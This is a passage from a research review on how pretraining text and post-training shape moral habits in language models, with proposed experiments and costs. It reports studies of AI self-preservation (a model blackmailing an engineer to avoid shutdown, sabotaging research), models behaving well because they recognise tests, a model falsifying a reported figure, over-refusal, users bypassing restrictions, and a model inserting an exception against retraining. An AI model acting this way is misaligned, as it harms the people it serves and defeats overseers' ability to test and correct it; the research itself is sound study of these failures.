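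Human readers would need to check the filter carefully. A keyword list wouldn't work, because "utilitarianism" appears in good philosophy as well as bad essays. If the filter were as imprecise as the harm classifier, most of the text it removed would be something other than formulaic essays.

Replacing the essays is harder than removing them, since 250,000 careful pieces are too many to commission. A language model would have to write most of them, and *Argument Collapse* suggests that its drafts would tend toward the formula they are supposed to replace. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that using a different model to generate their documents on animal welfare substantially changed the result, so the same models should write all the synthetic text in the experiment.

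#### What would it cost?

Tice and colleagues put one complete run at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a graphics processor common in AI training, or $35,000. Five versions would take 100,000 hours and cost $175,000. The two versions with added text would need 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, which would cost $5,500 at their price of about $500 per billion tokens, though careful writing would cost more.

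One run of each version isn't enough, because the effects may be small. Suppose that scores from repeated runs on identical data have a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be about

2.78 × 3 × √(2/3) ≈ 7 points,

where 2.78 is the usual multiplier for so few runs. Fifteen runs at full size would cost $525,000.

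A smaller model would make the repeats feasible. Minder and colleagues report that pretraining a model of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens took 6,300 GPU-hours, so 15 of those runs would take 94,500, slightly less than five of the larger runs. An even smaller model looks risky, because finding no effect of essays in it would be weak evidence about a large one. Their model of 1.7 billion parameters needed only 790 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens, but at that size the 18-point drop in risky choices shrank to about 2 points.

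#### What would count as an answer?

Researchers should test every version before and after post-training. In Minder and colleagues' study, the early reflections changed risky choices by only 2.8 points before post-training, and most of the 18.2-point difference appeared afterward.

The experiment needs to measure both headcounting and form. The drug-supply test described earlier would measure headcounting, and readers could score form in the model's written advice on everyday problems. The added essays should leave out some moral topics entirely, so that the model can also be tested on those topics.

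| Result after post-training | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Headcounting rises with more essays, rises less or not at all with the other form, and falls when essays are removed | The claim is right |
| It rises equally with more essays and with the other form | The dilemmas and verdicts matter, and the essay form doesn't |
| It rises with more essays but doesn't fall when they are removed | Essays can teach headcounting, but the web may hold too few to matter |
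| Only the written advice becomes more formulaic | Essays teach a style and not a position |
| Nothing changes, even at 1% | The claim is probably wrong for models of this size |

The version with replaced essays helps with a more practical question, whether developers should add careful writing. If it counts heads less than the version with essays removed, careful writing helps in its own right, and developers should add it whether or not they filter anything. If the two versions count heads equally, the expense of producing 250,000 careful essays would be hard to justify.

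The third and fifth results would need caution. A filter that missed most of the essays would also produce the third. The fifth, a finding of no difference, would rule out large effects but not one of 3 or 4 points, because the margin of error is 7 points. Researchers should decide before training how large an effect would matter.

A smaller first experiment would be to add the two kinds of text only in midtraining, starting each version from the same pretrained model. Midtraining accounts for 50 of the 550 billion tokens, so each version would take roughly 1,800 GPU-hours on the larger model. If more essays made the model decide by the number of people affected, that would justify the full experiment. If they didn't, the result would be inconclusive, because the reflections that changed models' values in pretraining did not do so in midtraining. This experiment also can't test the effect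 of removing essays, because the model has already learned from the ones on the web before midtraining begins.

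## What post-training keeps and what it changes

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, differences due to pretraining text shrank after post-training but didn't disappear. Moral habits could follow the same pattern, or they could originate in post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people (or another model) preferred. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

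### Moral concepts in base models

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for these concerns in seven base models and the seven assistants made from them.

The researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, plus a control set about breaches of social convention that aren't immoral. As a model reads a scenario, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. To find a direction for care, the researchers subtracted one average from another:

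v = (average activation for care scenarios) − (average activation for comparison scenarios).

Any other text is then scored by how far its activation points along v. If the model represents care, texts about suffering should score higher than texts about bad manners. The researchers also tested the directions on held-out Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

All five directions separated moral texts from control texts in all seven base models, though some only barely. At the best layer for each direction, moral texts scored between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations away from the control texts. At the low end, the two groups overlap almost completely. Choosing the best layer for each direction also somewhat inflates these figures.

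Post-training affected model families differently. It strengthened care in Llama 3.1 8B (by 0.35 standard deviations) and sanctity in Mistral 7B (by 0.25), but weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The two Llama models also became much more consistent from layer to layer. In some layers of a base model, a direction is reversed, meaning that the moral texts score below the control texts. Post-training cut the share of reversed layers from 25% to 3% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 33% to 4% in the 8B version, or from about 11 of its 32 layers to about one for an average foundation. A layer counts as reversed however small the difference in scores, so the base models may simply not have distinguished the two groups of texts in those layers.

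The researchers also pushed the models' activations along each direction while the models answered a moral questionnaire. The answers changed in the expected way, but by very different amounts across models. For pushes of the same relative size, the average effect in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.41 before post-training to 1.42 after it, whereas the Qwen base models responded two to four times as strongly as their assistants. A base model and its assistant can therefore share a moral concept that influences one model's answers much more than the other's.

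*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tracked moral representations through 25 stages of training in OLMo 3 and measured how closely their direction matched the one at the end of pretraining, with 1 being an exact match. Similarity was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and rose to 0.999 before supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.757, where it stayed through later stages. The study describes this drop as a single rotation that preserved the representation's structure. That may be right, but by this measure the representation was further from its final pretrained direction after fine-tuning than it had been at step 1,000.

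Pretraining, then, supplies moral concepts. Essays may contribute little to this, since novels, news and forum threads are also full of suffering and betrayal. None of the five directions concerns numbers of people. Researchers could use the same method to look for a headcount direction, by contrasting passages that settle a dilemma by counting people with passages that settle the same dilemma by appeal to a promise. If base models already had such a direction and pushing along it changed their verdicts, post-training could not be the only source of the habit of deciding by headcount.

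### Values that reward models inherit

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a language model that developers have adapted to score answers instead of writing them. It learns scores r that make the recorded preferences likely, where

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The assistant then learns to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it was before this step. If the training works perfectly, the odds of writing answer a rather than b become

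new odds = old odds × e^(β(r(a) − r(b))),

where β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose a model is nine times as likely to settle some dilemma by headcount as by weighing a promise, and the reward model prefers the second answer by enough to triple its odds. The model will still choose the headcount three times as often. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the odds stay at nine to one. So earlier habits survive this step unless the reward pushes against them fairly hard.

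The reward model also introduces biases, because developers build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked at how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

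Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern flipped when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values. In one case, the same developer had trained both kinds of model on the same preferences. The Gemma version's top answers were forms of "Love", while the Llama version's were forms of "Freedom".

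The results for moral foundations were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. This seems to reflect a tendency to produce those words more than a view about whether loyalty and sanctity are good.

The split between agency and communion also appeared in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before any post-training. To see how long it lasts, the researchers trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings:

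- With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training.
- It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome most of the difference between Llama and Gemma.
- Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.
- Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method deliberately preserves the underlying model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

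The researchers started this training from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so what lasted came from both pretraining and the two companies' post-training. However, the pretrained models had the same split.

A bigger limitation for moral essays is that the study measures differences between model families, so a habit that Llama and Gemma both learned from the same kind of web page would cancel out. The study shows that values from pretraining can survive a lot of preference data, but not whether a shared habit of deciding by the number of people affected is among them. To test that, researchers could give reward models two answers to the same dilemma, one based on numbers and one based on a promise, and see which scores higher as the preference data grows.

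### Political stances at each stage

Ceron and colleagues compared the political stances of models with those of their training data. They used two language models to sort sampled documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, with one of the two breaking ties. A third model, GPT-5.4 mini, then labeled each document's position on eight policies. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of 1 on 200 documents that people had also labeled. The two human annotators agreed well about environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89) but only moderately about restrictive financial policy (0.48), and moral verdicts may be at least as hard to label as policy positions.

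OLMo 3 is the one model in the study with public data for several stages:

| Stage | Documents that lean left or right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Midtraining | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Preference training | 2.3% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The correlation hardly changes from stage to stage, but correlation does not depend on scale. If fine-tuning tripled a model's stances on three issues, from 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, their correlation with the data would not change. The positions in the fine-tuning data were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

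Nor can the correlations show which stage the finished model's stances depend on. Imagine trying to explain its stance on each issue i as

mᵢ = a·xᵢ + b·yᵢ + error,

where xᵢ is the stance of the pretraining data and yᵢ that of the post-training data. If x and y have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimates of a and b is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were unrelated. If pretraining and post-training data agreed as closely as the pretraining corpora did with one another (0.96 on average), the variance would be about 13 times as large, with only eight issues to estimate from. Either stage might have been enough to produce the stances by itself.

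To apply the method to moral text, a researcher would need topics on which OLMo 3's web pages and example answers disagree. The researcher could score each set by how often it resolves dilemmas by comparing numbers. Suppose web pages on rationing drugs mostly compare the number of lives saved, while the example answers mostly appeal to promises or need. If OLMo's answers relied on the number of lives before fine-tuning, the example answers would be the likely cause if that stopped afterward, and the web pages would be if it continued. Enough examples may be hard to find, because only some 3,800 of about 145,000 sampled fine-tuning documents leaned politically left or right, and dilemmas involving numbers are probably much rarer than politics.

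### How fast example answers change a stance

Experiments that control the post-training data avoid this problem. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. They used two popular datasets not designed to teach values. WildChat contains people's real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers.

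Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised neutral answers by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. These shifts match the datasets, where 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

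The WildChat result complicates the claim about essays. Laying out both sides and declining to choose is one mark of a formulaic essay, but these models could pick up that neutrality from an older chatbot, GPT-3.5, within a few hundred or thousand training steps. Some of the neutral answers may have been closer to refusals than to balanced surveys. GPT-3.5 may have learned its neutrality from essays on the web or from its own post-training. Either way, a developer who removed every formulaic essay from the pretraining corpus could reintroduce the formula through the example answers used in post-training.

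Preference training on two standard datasets changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, whose preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in tone or length. A difference in stance therefore adds almost nothing to r(a) − r(b) in the formula for the odds. But in their table, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and by 27 with another, which is more than training on Alpaca changed views on immigration, so their description of "minimal to no" drift is too strong.

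When the answers in new training pairs took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points. A method that used a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model barely changed it. So preference training can change a moral default if the paired answers take opposite sides on the moral question and the method allows the change.

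Reversing a learned preference also depends on the method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples would predict. Reasoning before answering removed most of this excess.

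Liu, Xu and colleagues then tried to undo the preference in Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture worked, however strong the preference had become. DPO on an even mixture left the model close to where it started. If headcounting came from example answers, better example answers would be the first thing to try. They may not work on a habit learned from web text, because the researchers removed only preferences that fine-tuning had put there.

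Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides some evidence from much larger models too. Researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models were very similar to the public versions in how often they made the wrong choice in alignment dilemmas and how often they refused harmless requests, so the later stages of training seem to have added little on these measures. Because the comparison begins after fine-tuning, it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the example answers used in fine-tuning.

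A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. A model can evidently acquire or keep a trait without examples that openly show it, so deleting example answers that decide by the number of people affected might not be enough.

### The case for post-training as the cause

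Critics of preference training cite a case in which chatbots would not acknowledge that uttering an ethnic slur is far better than letting a nuclear bomb go off in a large city. Users who got around the models' restrictions received sensible answers, so the critics concluded that the models could judge the case correctly and that preference training had stopped them from doing so. This explanation is plausible because people who rate ordinary conversations have good reason to mark down slurs and never see the case with the bomb. The reward model may extend the penalty on slurs too far, or the assistant may overgeneralize from a reward model that is accurate on ordinary cases.

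If this is what happened, preference training caused a failure that is nearly the opposite of headcounting, because a model that only counted deaths would find the case easy. GPT-4o's refusals in the trolley tests are a similar failure, because they also lowered the share of answers that favored saving more people.

The example is also out of date. When someone asked a later Claude model to rank deaths and slurs by harm, it put the deaths first. That could be a general improvement or a fix for one notorious case. A prompt that gets around a model's restrictions also changes other parts of its behavior, so comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it is a better test of what post-training changes.

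In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave four chatbots and 285 people a set of moral dilemmas. The chatbots favored doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In a second experiment, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

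They then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Centaur makes the result convincing. A base model might seem unbiased only because it answers almost at random, but Centaur had learned to answer questions like these and still didn't show the biases. At least in Llama, the biases therefore come from something about training for chat, not from fine-tuning in general.

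A bias toward inaction works against saving the larger group whenever that requires someone to act. Samway and colleagues found that preference tuning moved models toward saving the larger group, but their dilemmas offered no option of doing nothing. Their finding is compatible with a bias toward inaction, since post-training could easily make a model both more reluctant to act and more inclined to save the larger group when it has to choose.

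*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared two assistants made from the same pretrained weights. The test has 248 scenarios, each in two forms. One asks the model which option a character should choose, and the other puts the model in the character's place and asks it to choose. In one scenario, an employee has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. If the reported figure is under 30, the hospital will get a bonus and several people will keep their jobs. OLMo 3 judged that the employee should report 38, but in the employee's place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

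OLMo 3's actions contradicted its own judgments in about a fifth of the scenarios used for this measure. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B also showed a detectable gap between judgment and action. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same Llama weights, showed no detectable gap. Web text can't explain the difference between the two Llama models, because both were pretrained on the same web text.

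Part of the gap between a model's judgments and its choices could come from the format, since the models reasoned before judging but acted by naming a single letter. To account for this, Reblitz-Richardson reran each scenario without the temptation, and OLMo 3 broke the rule less often. Reasoning about the stakes before acting also moved the models' choices back toward their judgments. Still, the experiment tests whether a model follows its judgment that the employee should report the true figure, and that judgment may well come from pretraining.

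### Dividing the credit between stages

The experiments on pretraining text changed the corpus and kept the post-training fixed, while Reblitz-Richardson compared post-training recipes on a fixed base model. To find out how much of a moral default comes from web text, researchers would have to vary both. These invented figures show the percentage of dilemmas that four models settle by number alone:

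| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual web text | 60 | 30 |
| Formulaic essays removed | 40 | 28 |

Removing the essays lowers headcounting by 20 points with recipe A but by only 2 with recipe B, because B removes most of what the essays teach anyway. Web text therefore has no single contribution independent of post-training. The 18-point difference measures how much its contribution changes between these two recipes.

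A developer who uses recipe B would have little reason to filter essays, while one who uses recipe A could filter them or switch recipes. Switching gives the larger drop here (30 points, against 20 for filtering) and takes much less compute to test, since it doesn't require pretraining a new model. A developer who had already pretrained a model on each corpus could try several recipes on both for a small fraction of the pretraining compute.

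## Training on better moral text

Developers can also change a post-training recipe by giving the model better moral writing to learn from. Researchers at Anthropic did this with advice, documents and stories, and their models misbehaved much less. Researchers at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for arguing well about dilemmas from classic novels. It became more decisive, but its moral judgment did not improve.

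### Teaching a model to give advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes an attempt to stop Anthropic's Claude models from acting unethically in fictional dilemmas. In the best known, an AI facing shutdown has evidence that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and could blackmail the engineer to try to save itself. In two others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three, Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

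The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. They then generated new replies by giving the assistant hidden instructions to think carefully about ethics and act openly, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant also resisted in these replies, but explained more fully why. In a third dataset, which they call "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

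| Training text | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in the advice never faces a temptation itself.

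As the last step in producing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. So training on replies about ethical dilemmas did little by itself, and the improvement depended on how the replies handled them.

This is some of the best evidence that better moral text helps when the topic stays the same. But the rewriting could have changed both Claude's advice and its reasons. The two sets of temptation transcripts make a cleaner comparison, because every reply in both sets was a refusal. Even there, the hidden instructions favored honesty and deference to human decisions, so the replies may have differed in the values they expressed as well as in the quality of their reasoning.

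#### Is the better text less formulaic?

Kutasov and colleagues print one advice transcript, chosen at random. A security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let software disrupt without human approval. Claude calls the problem "genuinely difficult" and declines to name a figure, both common in balanced essays. But most of the reply would not fit another subject. Claude asks what caused a blackout in 2019, suggests letting software act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse, and notes that a mistake during a heat wave would do more harm than one on a mild night.

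The paper's excerpts from the blackmail test also show a change in the kind of reason given. Before the training, a model writes that it must prevent its shutdown because otherwise it could no longer serve its goal. Afterward, a model writes that having the goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it", which accepts limits on the means instead of judging an act only by its outcome. Two excerpts are too few to show how common this shift was, and none of the tests measured headcounting.

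### Why practice on the test didn't carry over

Anthropic also runs an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on this audit, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on temptations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

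Kutasov and colleagues see blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure, and think that training on close copies of the test fixes only the symptom. They also conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This conclusion explains why fuller reasoning lowered the rate from 15% to 3%, but it explains the audit results less well, because the 85-million-token set apparently contained the fuller reasoning too. The advice may have done better because it covered a wider range of problems.

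If a developer replaced bad trolley essays with good ones, the model might discuss trolley problems thoughtfully but still base its answer on the number of people saved when a user asks how to ration a drug.

#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behavior came largely from pretraining. On this view, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. As evidence, they show that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI had a name other than Claude.

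They therefore trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This resembles Tice and colleagues' use of synthetic documents about AI, but it took place after pretraining. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories showed how the character thought through ordinary difficult conversations.

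The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web writing, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. So models can learn values from text written like a school report. But the researchers worked hard to avoid repetition by having Claude plan about a hundred types of document, with several subtypes of each, and by encouraging critical pieces as well as favorable ones.

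Even after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model can evidently learn to describe a moral outlook without fully adopting it. The same might be true of a model trained on many essays about what a Kantian would do.

The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas helpfulness training had reduced compassion in earlier experiments. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, so it was an easier test of whether values last.

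### How far the improvement extends

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of cases. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave in unfamiliar ones.

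Models may also recognize when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests largely because it recognized them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Some methods carried over to their audit and others didn't, and they learned which only by testing models on situations unlike the training.

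More encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers chose problems that public benchmarks already measure. Moral reasoning is harder to score, as the dispute over *MOREBENCH*'s criteria shows, so an agent that optimized for a moral reasoning score might only learn what the graders like.

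### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue well will also judge well. They used a language model to find 185 dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, all from PG19, a corpus of public-domain books. The model translated each dilemma into logical statements, and a logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. This filter was meant to exclude cases with an easy compromise, but it can't determine which duty matters more.

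The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, which also served as its own judge:

1. The model receives a dilemma and one of five ethical theories, and writes eight arguments that apply the theory.
2. It compares the arguments in pairs. The instructions list 15 aspects of quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. Only its choice of an overall winner counts.
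3. It sees each of the 28 pairs in both orders. If it changes its mind when the order changes, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A formula turns the wins and ties into a strength s for each argument.
5. Arguments that are longer than the others in the group lose some of their score, which leaves a reward r.
6. Training makes an argument more likely if its reward is above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it is below.

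The formula in step 4 is

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. In step 6, an argument with a reward of 0.8 in a group where the others average 0.1 would get an advantage of 0.7.

This procedure doesn't check whether the verdict is right. A strong utilitarian argument for stealing bread and a strong Kantian argument against it can both earn the model a high reward.

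#### Decisive but pliable

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on moral questions from other sources:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator of a conflict from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
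| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's writing changed as well. It used "must" and "should" more, and "because" and "though" less.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the premises that are easiest to find, which are those in the user's message. Someone who writes "My selfish sister won't lend me money" would then get firm advice that takes the sister's selfishness for granted. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but a prompting experiment fits it. When they put four selected example answers in the untrained model's prompt, its verdicts almost stopped depending on the order of the options (2.1%), but its acceptance of users' framing rose to 29.0%.

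However, the model was already pliable before training. Its tendency to side with the narrator hardly changed afterward, and it accepted the user's framing only slightly more often. A larger judge also found a rise in acceptance, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, so the two judges disagreed widely about what counts as acceptance. Each version was trained only once. The safest reading is that the training made the model more decisive without making it less pliable.

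#### Rewarding how an argument sounds

The judge mostly agreed with people, so poor judging probably doesn't explain the result. On human-written arguments where people had a strong preference, it picked the same winner 93% of the time when it gave a consistent answer. It also didn't seem to choose mainly by rhetoric, since its overall choices on the trained model's arguments followed its ratings for reasonableness and logic more closely than its ratings for persuasiveness.

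Even so, words such as "must" and "should" had the strongest association with reward of any writing feature the researchers tracked. A judge can apparently assess logic and still favor an argument that sounds resolute. Human raters might do the same, since the judge's preferences resembled theirs. Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem when they used the reward model from their preference training to pick which temptation transcripts to train on. The result was worse than when they simply kept the transcripts in which the AI resisted.

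Taking the dilemmas from novels made little difference to the model's style. A version trained on synthetic dilemmas learned most of the same habits almost as strongly, so the habits came mainly from the reward. But this is little evidence about the value of training on literature, because the model never learned to predict the novels' text. It saw a summary of each dilemma, usually with a short quotation, and then learned from its own arguments.

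A judge used to select training text may favor confident, well-organized writing. It could then rate the invented trolley essay above a hesitant letter by someone who has thought harder about the case.

### Moral training during pretraining

A more ambitious proposal is to shape a model's moral character during pretraining by introducing moral ideas in stages:

1. Simple examples teach basic concepts such as harm, trust and deception.
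2. More varied examples show the same concepts in unfamiliar forms, such as manipulation that looks like help.
3. Conflicts between values teach the model to weigh them and to accept that some cases have no fully satisfactory answer.
4. Stories about admirable people and AIs give the model a stable character to which these commitments belong.

The case for training on better moral text rests partly on the idea that post-training can only select and refine a character that pretraining has already made available. A model that learned early what betrayal is might also learn more from later novels and news, because it could learn the moral point of a story as well as the plot. If moral understanding were closely tied to the model's other abilities, it would also be hard to remove without damaging them.

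The proposal includes no experiment. Its main support is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which kept the safety material the same and varied when it entered training. Models were often most robust when this material entered after 20% to 60% of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that introducing reflections early changed a model's values more than introducing them later. Both results suggest that timing matters, but neither study tested whether moral concepts should come in a particular order.

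A direct test would train two models on the same moral texts, one in stages and the other in random order. Without the second model, researchers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the staging or from the texts themselves.

The proposal acknowledges that success would also have a drawback, because moral habits that outlast attempts to remove them are hard to correct if the developer chose the wrong ones.

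### Whose moral writing is good?

In the replies to *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a commenter with a philosophy degree asked whether it is risky to filter a dataset for good philosophy when philosophers disagree about what philosophy is. If a model wrote everything like Jacques Derrida, many philosophers in the analytic tradition, which values explicit argument, would call the result bad philosophy. A committed phenomenologist might say that an analytic model's work isn't philosophy at all. The commenter added that ChatGPT already seems analytic by default, which their friends in the continental tradition dislike.

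Dai replied with a partial plan to work out, probably with analytic methods, what people in both traditions are doing when they philosophize, and then decide what to do next. The phenomenologist could fairly object that this lets the analytic side choose the method.

Another commenter wondered about fine-tuning on Shelly Kagan's course on death and the work of Derek Parfit and David Lewis. All three are widely admired analytic philosophers, but the list isn't neutral on headcounting. Parfit argued that the number of people saved matters, in reply to John Taurek, who had argued that it doesn't, and Kagan is a prominent defender of consequentialism. A model trained on their work might produce much better arguments than a student essay contains, but also give more weight to outcomes. A curator's verdict on the training might therefore depend on whether the goal was better arguments or less headcounting.

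Anthropic sets its standard for moral text by writing a constitution, and has Claude revise training text to fit it. This makes the standard explicit, so outsiders can criticize it, but the company still chooses it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say they do not favor any of their five moral theories, though they note that all five are Western.

The model that writes the training text can also influence its content. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to produce documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception for changes a model "finds abhorrent", and the training then failed to make the model consent to objectionable retraining. This is one user's anecdote, but it gives curators a good reason to read the instructions a model writes for itself as well as a sample of the results.

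Curators can avoid some disputes by judging how a text reasons instead of what it concludes. One method is to ask reviewers who reject the conclusion whether the text describes their own view fairly and makes an argument they would need to answer. A Kantian can often tell a good utilitarian essay from a bad one. This method would help more with disagreements within a tradition than with those between traditions, where reviewers may not agree that the text contains an argument.

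### What a curator could do now

The advice dataset is practical to imitate because it was small. At the price Tice and colleagues paid for synthetic text, 3 million tokens would cost $1.50. Using a better writing model and several rounds of revision would cost more, but still very little. If each question and its reply totaled 1,000 tokens, there would be 3,000 pairs, which one person could read in 250 hours at five minutes per pair.

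The curator should start with the problems people bring to chatbots. Kutasov and colleagues found that model-written questions tended to be too long and tidy, so real questions, used with permission, would be better. A short published standard could guide the replies. It might require each reply to use the facts of the case, give reasons its conclusion depends on, and state what new fact would change the advice.

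To test whether the quality of the reasoning matters, the curator needs a second set with the same questions and verdicts but formulaic replies. A third set, of ordinary chat on other subjects, would show the effect of fine-tuning alone. The curator would train a separate copy of the same model on each set, then put every copy through the same further post-training.

| Check | Sign that the training failed |
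|---|---|
| Ask about moral topics missing from the training text | The model improves only on the topics it practiced |
| Run the drug-supply test, with and without the promise | The promise still has no effect once the numbers differ |
| Have each person in a conflict tell the story | The model sides with whoever is speaking |
| Include a doubtful claim in the question | The advice depends on the claim without questioning it |
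| Swap the order of the options | The verdict changes |
| Reduce the model's awareness of being tested | Its answers get worse |
| Test again after further post-training | The improvement disappears |

The curator should not use these checks to choose the training text, because the checks would then no longer be a fair test. Passing only the order check would mean little, since the model trained on arguments from novels got better at that check but worse at fables.

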